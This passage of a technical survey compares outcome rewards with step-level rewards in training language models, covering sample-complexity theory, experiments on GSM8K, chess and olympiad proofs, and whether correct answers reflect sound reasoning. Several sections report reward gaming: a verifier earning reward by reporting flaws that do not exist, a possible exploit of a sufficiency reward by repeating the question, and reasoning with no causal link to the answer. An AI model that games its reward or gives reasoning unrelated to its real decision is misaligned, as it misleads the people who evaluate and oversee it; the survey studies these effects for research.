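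Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that ordinary training stops too soon, and that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. This is plausible because the longest run in the table above lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But later tests of their models give this little support. The ProRL model was one of the two small models that fell behind their base model in Chen Yang's test on competition problems. Shan Yang tested its successor, ProRL v2, on physics at the token limit used in its training, and its whole gain came from finishing within that limit. Across the 20 models in that study, reach had almost no correlation with the number of training steps. These tests cover mainly mathematics and physics, so longer training may still help more on tasks that are rarer in pretraining data.

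Outcome feedback may also build new skills out of old ones, as Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). Suppose a model can reverse a word and can move each letter one place along the alphabet, but rarely manages to do one after the other. If it succeeds occasionally, outcome feedback can make the combination reliable, and the model may then be able to chain more operations than it did in training. In the arithmetic experiment by Ran-Milo and colleagues, a model trained only on easier problems similarly solved most of the harder ones. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means the individual operations, which the model could already do, or the combination.

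### When is a solution too rare to count?

Given enough attempts, a program that typed tokens at random would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but their argument relies on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, a number that developers can feasibly run. The argument is strong for problems of that kind but much weaker for long problems, where small changes at each step can turn a practically impossible solution into a common one.

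Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It gets all ten right about once in ten million attempts. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, a developer would have to generate about 50 billion tokens, on average, to see one success. If training raises the chance of each correct choice to 80%, the model solves the problem 11% of the time. The base model could already make every one of these choices, and training made each only four times as likely. Even if this counts as sharpening, it makes a practical difference, because sampling from the base model would almost never have produced the solution.

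Training with outcome feedback couldn't achieve this on that problem alone, since every attempt would fail. It could do so through easier problems that require two or three of the same choices. That would also explain why the mix of training problems mattered so much in the work of Ran-Milo and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues. The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this effect, because base models can already solve most of the problems in them within a few hundred attempts.

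### The mathematics results of 2026

Frontier systems have solved problems that no person had. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the model received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture that month, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

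Those solutions can't be copies of finished human proofs, because none existed. The results make it hard to argue that language models can only reproduce solutions they have seen. Yue and colleagues make a weaker claim, based on comparing a trained model with its own base model, and OpenAI's results include no such comparison. OpenAI's systems combine pretraining, several stages of post-training and a great deal of computation while solving the problem, and any of these could be responsible for a particular proof. To isolate the effect of outcome feedback, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

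A base model of that size could quite possibly solve some of the problems if it had enough attempts. Rare solutions are also most valuable in mathematics, because a program can check formal proofs and find one success among thousands of failures. A developer with such a checker has good reason to care about the solutions that ordinary outcome feedback loses, even if the trained model is much better on its first attempt.

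## How much does feedback on each step speed up learning?

Step-level feedback looks most valuable when a model almost never succeeds. A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Success quickly becomes rarer as tasks get longer. If a task requires 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 50% per step, it succeeds in about one in a million.

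A judge who marks all 20 steps provides far more information than the final result alone. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, the marks provide 9.4 bits per attempt and the final result provides 0.53 bits, a ratio of about 18. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, the marks provide 20 bits and the final result provides 0.00002 bits, a ratio of about a million.

The model doesn't necessarily learn 18 or a million times faster, because the bits in a verdict may not show it how to solve the problem. A judge who marked only whether each line ended with a full stop could also supply 20 bits. Outcome feedback also accumulates over attempts, since each final result is evidence about every step. In 300 attempts at the easier task, about 30 get any given step wrong. If that step made no difference, about 4 of the 30 would still succeed, so if all 30 fail, that is fairly good evidence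 that the step matters. The same 300 attempts provide similar evidence about the other 19 steps.

Attempts usually cost much less than careful judgments of steps, so developers might forgo step-level feedback if they then needed 18 times as many attempts, but not if they needed a million times as many. Theorists therefore study whether the number of extra attempts grows modestly or exponentially with the length of the task.

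### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose a lock has 20 two-position switches and opens only when every switch is right. Someone who learns only whether the lock opened needs about a million random attempts on average. If a judge marks each switch right or wrong, one attempt is enough to learn the correct setting. If the feedback is the number of correct switches, 21 attempts are enough. After the first attempt, the person changes each switch in turn, one per attempt, and sees whether the number rises or falls. The count is a single score for the whole attempt, but every step affects it because it is a sum over steps.

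Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this. They start with stored attempts, each with one total reward between 0 and 1, and a set of candidate functions that assign a reward to every step. The learner chooses the function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, using half the attempts. It then labels the steps of the other half with that function and passes them to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge a policy π by no more than

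$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here J(π) is the policy's true average reward, and the other J is its average under the fitted step rewards. H is the number of steps (the horizon), n is the number of attempts, and |ℛ| is the number of candidate functions. The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. For the same accuracy, a task twice as long needs up to eight times as many attempts, which is a large increase but far less than exponential growth.

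C measures coverage, which is how well the stored attempts include the steps the new policy would take. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the old policy did. If the old policy set each switch at random and the new one always chooses "up", C is 2. A stricter measure, trajectory coverage, compares how likely the two policies are to produce the same whole attempt. For 20 switches that ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, and a bound based on it would be useless for long tasks.

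Step-level coverage is enough, which is surprising because fitted rewards can be wrong at every step and still add up to the right total. Suppose a solution reaches a halfway result by algebra or a diagram and finishes with a formula or counting. The data include every combination except a diagram followed by counting. The fitted rewards match all the recorded totals, but the reward for algebra is 0.3 too high. The rewards for the formula and counting must then each be 0.3 too low, because both follow algebra in the data. The reward for the diagram must be 0.3 too high, because the formula also follows it. The errors for the diagram and counting therefore cancel, so the fitted total is right for the missing combination too.

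The full proof extends this reasoning to every situation that many attempts pass through. If the errors before such a situation varied much between attempts, some recorded totals would not match. Large errors can remain only in situations that the old policy rarely reached, and the new policy reaches those at most C times as often.

This argument relies on different attempts reaching the same state, which makes it hard to apply to language models. If the state is everything the model has written so far, two attempts that differ in their first word can never reach the same state afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage is then equivalent to trajectory coverage. Their theorem is therefore more useful for robots, which can reach the same position by many routes, than for chains of thought.

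Models can still treat differently worded solutions as similar, and experiments suggest that this helps. Fan and colleagues trained judges on verdicts about whole solutions, and the judges learned to locate individual mistakes. The improvement appeared in models from the Llama, SmolLM and Qwen families and in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. However, those judges could already reason about mathematics, which is a large advantage over a learner that has only the totals.

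### Which step rewards are safe

Monte Carlo labels estimate the Q-value, the chance of success after taking a step. Jia and colleagues prove that training a policy to maximise its total Q-value can produce a worse policy than training it on final results. Maximising the total advantage, where a step's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success, always favours the same best policy as final results do.

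Their counterexample has two steps, which can be thought of as choosing a method and then carrying it out. Algebra always succeeds when done carefully and never when done carelessly. Trial and error succeeds two thirds of the time when done carefully and half the time when done carelessly. The policy used to estimate the step rewards chooses algebra and is careless with either method, so its chance of success is 0 after choosing algebra and would be 1/2 after choosing trial and error.

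| Plan | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful algebra | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Careful trial and error | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

Q-values favour trial and error because they count its 1/2 chance of success twice, once when the model chooses the method and again as part of the 2/3. An advantage counts only the change in the chance of success, so the second step gets 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. For any policy, the advantages add up on average to its true reward minus that of the policy used for the estimates. The reward being subtracted is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

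According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step rewards preserve the best behaviour if every action that maximises their expected total also maximises the expected outcome. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, meets this condition by giving each situation a score and rewarding the change in score. The scores of intermediate situations cancel out when the rewards are added up, so a model can't increase its total reward by passing through promising situations on its way to a wrong answer.

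These results favour the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues over the Monte Carlo labels of *Math-Shepherd*. But *Math-Shepherd* did improve its policy with those labels, so the failure does not always occur. Safe rewards can also be uninformative, for example when the policy used for the estimates is too strong.

### When totals are not enough

The guarantee for stored attempts requires good coverage, a reward that is a sum over steps, and a set of candidate functions that is not too large and includes the true one. The lock with pass-or-fail feedback violates either the first or the second condition, depending on how we define a state.

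If the state records all the earlier switches, the result is a sum of step rewards, with 0 for every switch except the last. But a random attempt sets all 20 switches correctly once in a million tries, while a policy that can open the lock does so every time, so C is about a million and coverage fails. If the state records only which switch comes next, C is 2, but the result is no longer a sum of step rewards because the effect of each switch depends on all the others. A language model that succeeds once in a million attempts is like the first case, since its state is the whole text.

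Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calculates how many more attempts a learner needs when it sees only the outcome, treating tasks where the outcome is the sum of the step rewards separately from tasks where every step must succeed. For sums, if the data has good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy on a task of H steps takes a number of attempts proportional to H⁴/ε², compared with H³/ε² when the learner sees every step reward. Step rewards therefore reduce the number of attempts by a factor of H, or about 20 for a 20-step task, ignoring constants. Jia and colleagues' comparison had allowed for a gap of H³, which would be 8,000 for the same task. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can avoid the remaining factor of H. Their hardest case is a simple chain with two choices per step, so the gap comes purely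 from compressing H rewards into one number.

If every step must succeed, the number of attempts needed can provably grow like 2ᴴ, even when C is at most 2. For H = 20, the bound implies that a learner needs at least 262,144 stored attempts to get its average shortfall below one eighth. Mathematical proofs and programs are often closer to this case than to one where the scores for each step are added up, because one wrong step can spoil the result.

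Both of these papers study learning from stored attempts, whereas *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner collect new ones. With good coverage, outcome feedback again requires at most about H times as many attempts as step-level feedback. But the simple method of fitting step rewards first and then using them to explore can fail completely, because a mistaken reward function may lead the learner to avoid the attempts that would correct it. The paper's algorithm prevents this by fitting the rewards and the predictions of future reward together.

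Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which the gap is exponential. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, a number of attempts proportional to d²/ε² is enough, but with only the total, the number grows exponentially in d. With only two steps, length can't explain the gap. It arises because each step reward has a simple form that makes it easy to learn, and the sum of the two loses that form. The guarantee based on coverage doesn't rule out this gap, because the task is easy with step rewards due to their form rather than coverage.

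### Finding a good attempt

A learner may have a verifier that correctly scores every attempt and still be unable to find an attempt that scores well. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study this problem in a simplified language model where training changes only the final layer. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, each from a vocabulary of size k. They count how many times the learner must query the verifier.

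If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, outcome feedback needs a number of checks roughly proportional to 1/α. When α is 1%, that is about 100 checks, which is manageable. But if the base model does no better than guessing, the number can grow like kᴺ, where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is the vocabulary size. With step rewards, it grows only like Nk. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 2, kᴺ is about a million and Nk is 40.

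In one study's experiment on artificial data, some prompts started with almost no chance of a correct response. Training with step rewards raised that chance, but training with outcome rewards did not. The study also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 MATH problems. Post-training raised the chance of a correct response on most problems, but neither model answered the hardest ones correctly. This fits the evidence that training with outcome feedback seldom teaches a model to produce solutions that its base model almost never writes.

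Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu explain that the result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who showed that a learner can discover how to score attempts from a moderate amount of data. The new bound counts the attempts the learner has to score afterwards, and it applies even if a learned reward model does the scoring.

However, step rewards are unusually powerful in this setting because the learner can keep trying tokens until it finds the right one before moving on. A judge who can check every token this way effectively knows the solution already. In ordinary training, the model finishes an attempt before anyone judges it, so after an early mistake it can't go back and try the later steps from a correct opening. Real problems also have many correct solutions, so success by chance is more likely than 1 in kᴺ.

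### Less established estimates

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) argues that final results carry exponentially less signal about a step the earlier it comes, because each later step makes a good start harder to tell from a bad one. If 85% of the signal survives each step, only about 4% survives 20 steps. In Emadi's example of a semiconductor factory, 10,000 tested wafers are enough to trace faults back about 47 stages at that rate, or 72 stages if 90% of the signal survives each stage.

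More attempts from the same starting point help only up to a limit, because their results tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of attempts helps more than 10 independent ones would. Emadi also warns against adding up step scores when every step has to be right. On a 100-step task, a model that gets 99% of steps right scores 99 on average but gets every step right only 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score but raises the chance of success to 90%.

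Emadi argues that this setting falls outside the one Jia and colleagues study, because coverage worsens exponentially with length. How far the result applies to reasoning depends on how much later steps obscure the effects of earlier ones. An early arithmetic error that the model never corrects usually has a clear effect on the final answer, however many steps follow.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), puts the benefit of supervising steps at a factor proportional to n/log n for a chain of n steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 6.7 for 20 steps. The rate matches the gap between Joshi and colleagues' bounds for learning from visible chains and from answers alone, so it applies more to learning from examples than to trial and error. Emadi's preprint and Guo's thesis each have a single author and are less established than the other results. The case for an exponential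 gap doesn't depend on them, because Ren and Xie, and separately Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, prove one under explicit conditions.

The estimates range from a factor of 20 or less to a factor of a million, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about partial success. If better attempts earn noticeably higher scores and the data already include the right steps, a learner can infer the step rewards without being given them. If nearly every attempt scores 0, the learner has almost nothing to learn from. Developers can often fix this without a step judge by including easier problems or giving hints.

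### Judging a step after an earlier mistake

The speed of learning also depends on how the judge treats steps that follow a mistake. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that learns functions of k hidden bits in a longer string. One of these is the function Wies and colleagues used, which tells whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The model again combines the bits in pairs, round by round, so 8 hidden bits take three rounds.

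Reinforcement learning with step rewards can provably teach all three rounds in a single large update. The judge marks each round based on what the model wrote in the previous round, even if that was wrong, so the model can learn the second round before it has mastered the first.

In one form of imitation, the model continues from its own output, but training compares the result with a fixed correct solution. The model then learns one round per update, because until it gets the first round right, the correct answer for the second doesn't match the bits it is working from. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning avoids this through teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one, so the model also learns the whole chain at once.

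The same difference would arise in the pens problem if a model wrote "3 × 12 = 35" and then "35 − 7 = 28". A judge that checks only the subtraction would approve the second step, and the model would learn something useful about subtracting, but a judge that compares the step with the reference solution would reject it because the reference has 29. Lyu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning also slows to one round at a time when its judge compares steps with a reference solution. The order of learning thus depends on the feedback as well as on the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

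With only a final reward, the model gets almost no guidance on the odd-or-even task, because the gradient is nearly the same for every possible hidden set, and 32 input bits allow over four billion such sets. The proofs for the other methods assume a much simplified transformer whose connections already specify which round's results to use next, so the single update is a result about order, not a realistic training time.

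The theory suggests that stopping at the first mistake, as the OpenAI labellers did, is a disadvantage in reinforcement learning, because a model that often fails early gets little feedback on its later steps.

### Reinforcement learning runs

Experiments are needed to show how much step rewards help in practice, because the theorems are about the best possible learner. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares outcome rewards and step rewards in an experiment at New York University, about the size of a student project. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Every run used GRPO with the same settings, including five attempts per problem and 580 updates. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty for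 writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

| Weight on step reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |

Step rewards alone led by 10 points. With 1,319 test questions, that difference is much too large to come from the choice of questions. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Adding a small amount of step reward lowered accuracy by over 4 points. The researchers attribute this drop to conflicting signals, but it could also come from variation between runs.

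In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the reasoning traces were valid after training on step rewards alone, compared with 40% after training on outcomes. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which step rewards led to more valid reasoning. The step-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions, and a smaller share of their steps matched. The model apparently learned to get more answers right, but not to write the tidy solutions that the reward was meant to encourage.

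Other comparisons mostly show smaller gains in accuracy. The gain was about 4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Gadetsky and colleagues trained with their unsupervised scorer, and about 7 points for Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards. Progress rewards also improved sample efficiency fivefold to sixfold. This is the most direct measurement of speed, and it is much closer to the modest theoretical gaps than to the exponential ones.

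None of these runs tests the conditions under which theory predicts an enormous advantage. In GSM8K, 1,168 of the 1,319 test problems need five steps or fewer, and even a model that got each step right only half the time would solve a five-step problem once in 32 attempts on average. The step-trained model's 10-point lead at New York University therefore probably comes less from the length of the task than from the reference solutions, which gave it correct intermediate results that the outcome-trained model never received.

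## Does a correct answer mean the reasoning was sound?

As in the New York University experiment, a model can get more answers right while fewer of its solutions are valid. In sound reasoning, every written step is valid and the answer depends on those steps. The first condition fails if a model writes "3 × 12 = 35" and then "35 − 7 = 29", reaching the correct answer through two errors. The second fails if a model settles on 29 before writing anything, then adds a correct calculation, but would have answered 29 even if the calculation had come out differently.

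Someone who only needs the number of pens can ignore whether the steps are valid and whether the answer depends on them. A pupil learning arithmetic needs valid steps. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to learn how it makes decisions also needs the answer to depend on those steps.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) was the first careful comparison of step-level and outcome feedback. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K and had people check the steps in 200 correct answers from most versions of the model. The trace error is the share of correct answers with at least one faulty step.

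The version trained on outcomes alone started with five worked examples in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, was trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. Another version was trained on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which the researchers count as process-based because they show the steps. The researchers also trained an outcome reward model on final answers and a process reward model on human labels for the steps in 1,560 solutions. They used both reward models to choose among 96 finished solutions and, in some versions, to select solutions or steps for further training.

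| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome feedback | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
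| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained with outcome feedback got nearly as many final answers right as models trained by imitation, although they needed only a few tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But when their final answers were right, their reasoning contained faulty steps much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

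The paper reports a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with a different, 540-billion-parameter model that had seen worked examples only in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from one of the paper's own models, which imitated human solutions and then learned from an outcome reward model. That model had no human labels on its own steps, so the fall in error doesn't measure the benefit of step labels.

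The outcome reward model worked so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. Fan and colleagues later found a similar effect in judges that were trained on verdicts about whole solutions and learned to locate mistakes.

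Valid steps also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the system could decline to answer the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained by imitation, but only threefold for the model trained on outcomes.

The estimates of trace error are noisy. The estimate for outcome feedback is 19.8%, but it falls to 7.9% if both human raters must find a fault and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The range for imitation is 4.8% to 18.0%. The researchers also warn that mathematics may make outcome feedback look better than it would in other subjects, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer.

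### Why outcome feedback can still favour sound reasoning

Faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, but usually less often than sound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this difference is enough for outcome feedback to favour sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt is right, and β the chance that an attempt with faulty reasoning is right. In large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

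$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{faulty}}=\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts are right 90% of the time and faulty ones 20% of the time. The average advantage is then +1.00 for sound attempts and −0.43 for faulty ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the verifier never reads it.

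However, 34% of the right answers in the same example come from faulty reasoning, and each gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a right answer with sound reasoning. A faulty method that usually gives the right answer will therefore become more common, even if faulty reasoning becomes rarer overall. Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is right, so any faulty reasoning in that group goes uncorrected.

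This may explain a result from Wen and colleagues' own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption can fail if pretraining has left a model with wrong ideas that happen to produce correct answers.

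Their main experiment compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with outcome feedback. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has a right answer and reasoning that an 8-billion-parameter judge model approves. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts, but the base model caught up when only answers counted. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics problems. In a separate training run, the improvement appeared within 20 steps.

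The result depends heavily on the judge. The researchers had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. But with 1,024 attempts, a single mistaken approval can make a problem count as solved. The judge was also trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained largely on outcomes, so it may be more likely to approve reasoning in that style. When Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves, they found no such advantage for a trained model on AIME, though they could judge only six problems.

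### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Valid steps can still have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each token and making it answer immediately. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

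Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and increases with the difference between them. If a model gives 29 a probability of 0.95 throughout, its reasoning scores 0. If the probability is 0.10 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the second, the score is about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

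They also measured whether someone else could work out the answer from the reasoning. They removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. Reasoning that fails is too vague to check, but a pass doesn't rule out errors or omitted steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their main results come from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can check. Outcome feedback generally raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

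The likely reason is that the model could do many of these tasks without writing out any reasoning. On tasks where its reasoning had ended up with low scores on both measures, the model did about 5 points better on average when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer directly. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better when trained with reasoning. Outcome feedback thus reinforces the use of written steps only when they help the model find the answer.

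Training the model to imitate a small set of explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, before outcome feedback largely fixed the problem. The researchers tested this on eight tasks with scores near zero, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. With 64 examples, causal importance after outcome feedback was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the reasoning was sufficient about 65% of the time instead of less than 10%. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to at least 50% with the larger sets of examples.

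Adding either measure to the reward also worked, and it didn't require examples from a stronger model. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model might exploit the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetitions before testing. The extra rewards didn't reliably help the model learn tasks on which its accuracy was near zero, because they contain no information about how to solve those tasks.

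### Checking claims against exact rules

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the content of the steps directly. They trained models to find the best move in chess puzzles, where most claims can be checked against the rules or a strong chess program. The models first imitated 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format, which lets software extract every claim without interpreting free text. For each candidate move, the analyses include whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play will probably continue, and the player's chance of winning.

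Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{move}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k$$

where rₖ scores one kind of claim, wₖ is its weight and λ sets the importance of the claims as a whole. A claimed chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the chess program's estimate, and none if it is off by more than 10. The weights shift during training towards the claims the model still gets wrong most often.

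| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Final move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then outcome feedback | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Or outcome feedback and rule checks | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
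| Then outcome feedback | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Or outcome feedback and rule checks | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Checking the claims greatly improved the analysis without reducing accuracy. The decline under outcome feedback alone is harder to interpret, because the researchers count a missing estimate as an error of 100 points. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes had an average error of 100 points and no agreement with its own analysis, so it had probably stopped writing estimates. Leaving out a claim makes reasoning less informative, but doesn't make it false.

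The answers also depended more on the written analysis after training with rule checks. When the researchers altered the estimates so that a different move looked best, Qwen3-8B changed its final move in 94% of positions after this training, compared with 42% after outcome feedback alone.

A small model showed a similar pattern on GSM8K, where its accuracy was about 76% with or without checks on the arithmetic and on whether the answer matched the reasoning. With the checks, 90.5% of the written calculations were correct, compared with 65.8% without them, and 88.9% of the answers matched the reasoning, compared with 62.1%.

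Kim and colleagues also tried using the language model GPT-4o-mini to reward relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The resulting model often appeared to think out loud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini scored a self-questioning style as careful analysis. Two other language models rated the trained model's reasoning 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the model trained with rule checks and 2.7 from both for a Qwen model trained on outcomes alone. By these ratings, GPT-4o-mini's rewards brought no improvement over training on outcomes alone, though a more capable judge might do better.

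Exact rules avoid this problem but cover fewer claims. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards separate parts of a logical argument by checking their verdicts and formal proofs, but doesn't check every sentence of the reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to help train models that judge proofs in ordinary language.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof problem has no final answer to compare with a key, because the question already states the conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade the argument itself. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw scores 0. Like outcome feedback, this method gives one score for the whole solution, but the score depends on the reasoning.

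Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grades came to theirs. But it could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a 0 while reporting flaws that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without changing the accuracy of the grades.

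The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. If its output has the right format, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's grade, s′ is the model's own grade and m is the meta-verifier's score for its self-assessment. A model that writes a proof with minor errors and accurately describes them earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns at most 0.50. For a fatally flawed proof, honesty earns up to 0.24 and a claim of perfection earns nothing.

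As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real. In the last two rounds of training, the resulting labels completely replaced human ones. With extensive searching and checking, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

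DeepSeek then brought the approach to a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025), which also reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO. In *QED-Nano* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues adapted proof grading to a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, including some incorrect ones, and then trained it using grades from 0 to 7. Each problem had its own marking scheme, which might give 4 points for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it repeats, so an incomplete proof could still earn some reward. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem.

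Automatic graders can still overrate proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the average automatic grade for DeepSeekMath-V2 on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench was 73.8%, 11.9 points above the human rating. With a revised grading rule, the automatic grade was 4.2 points below the human rating.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely reused DeepSeek's rewards but dropped the one for self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It accepted a proof only if its verifier gave it a perfect score all 16 times. If each judgment independently missed a flaw half the time, all 16 would miss it in only about one flawed proof in 65,000. But judges with the same misconception can all miss the same flaw. The system's own grades added up to about 32 points, as did those of a separate panel of models.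 Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave only one point each.

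## Which training signal generalises best and forgets least?

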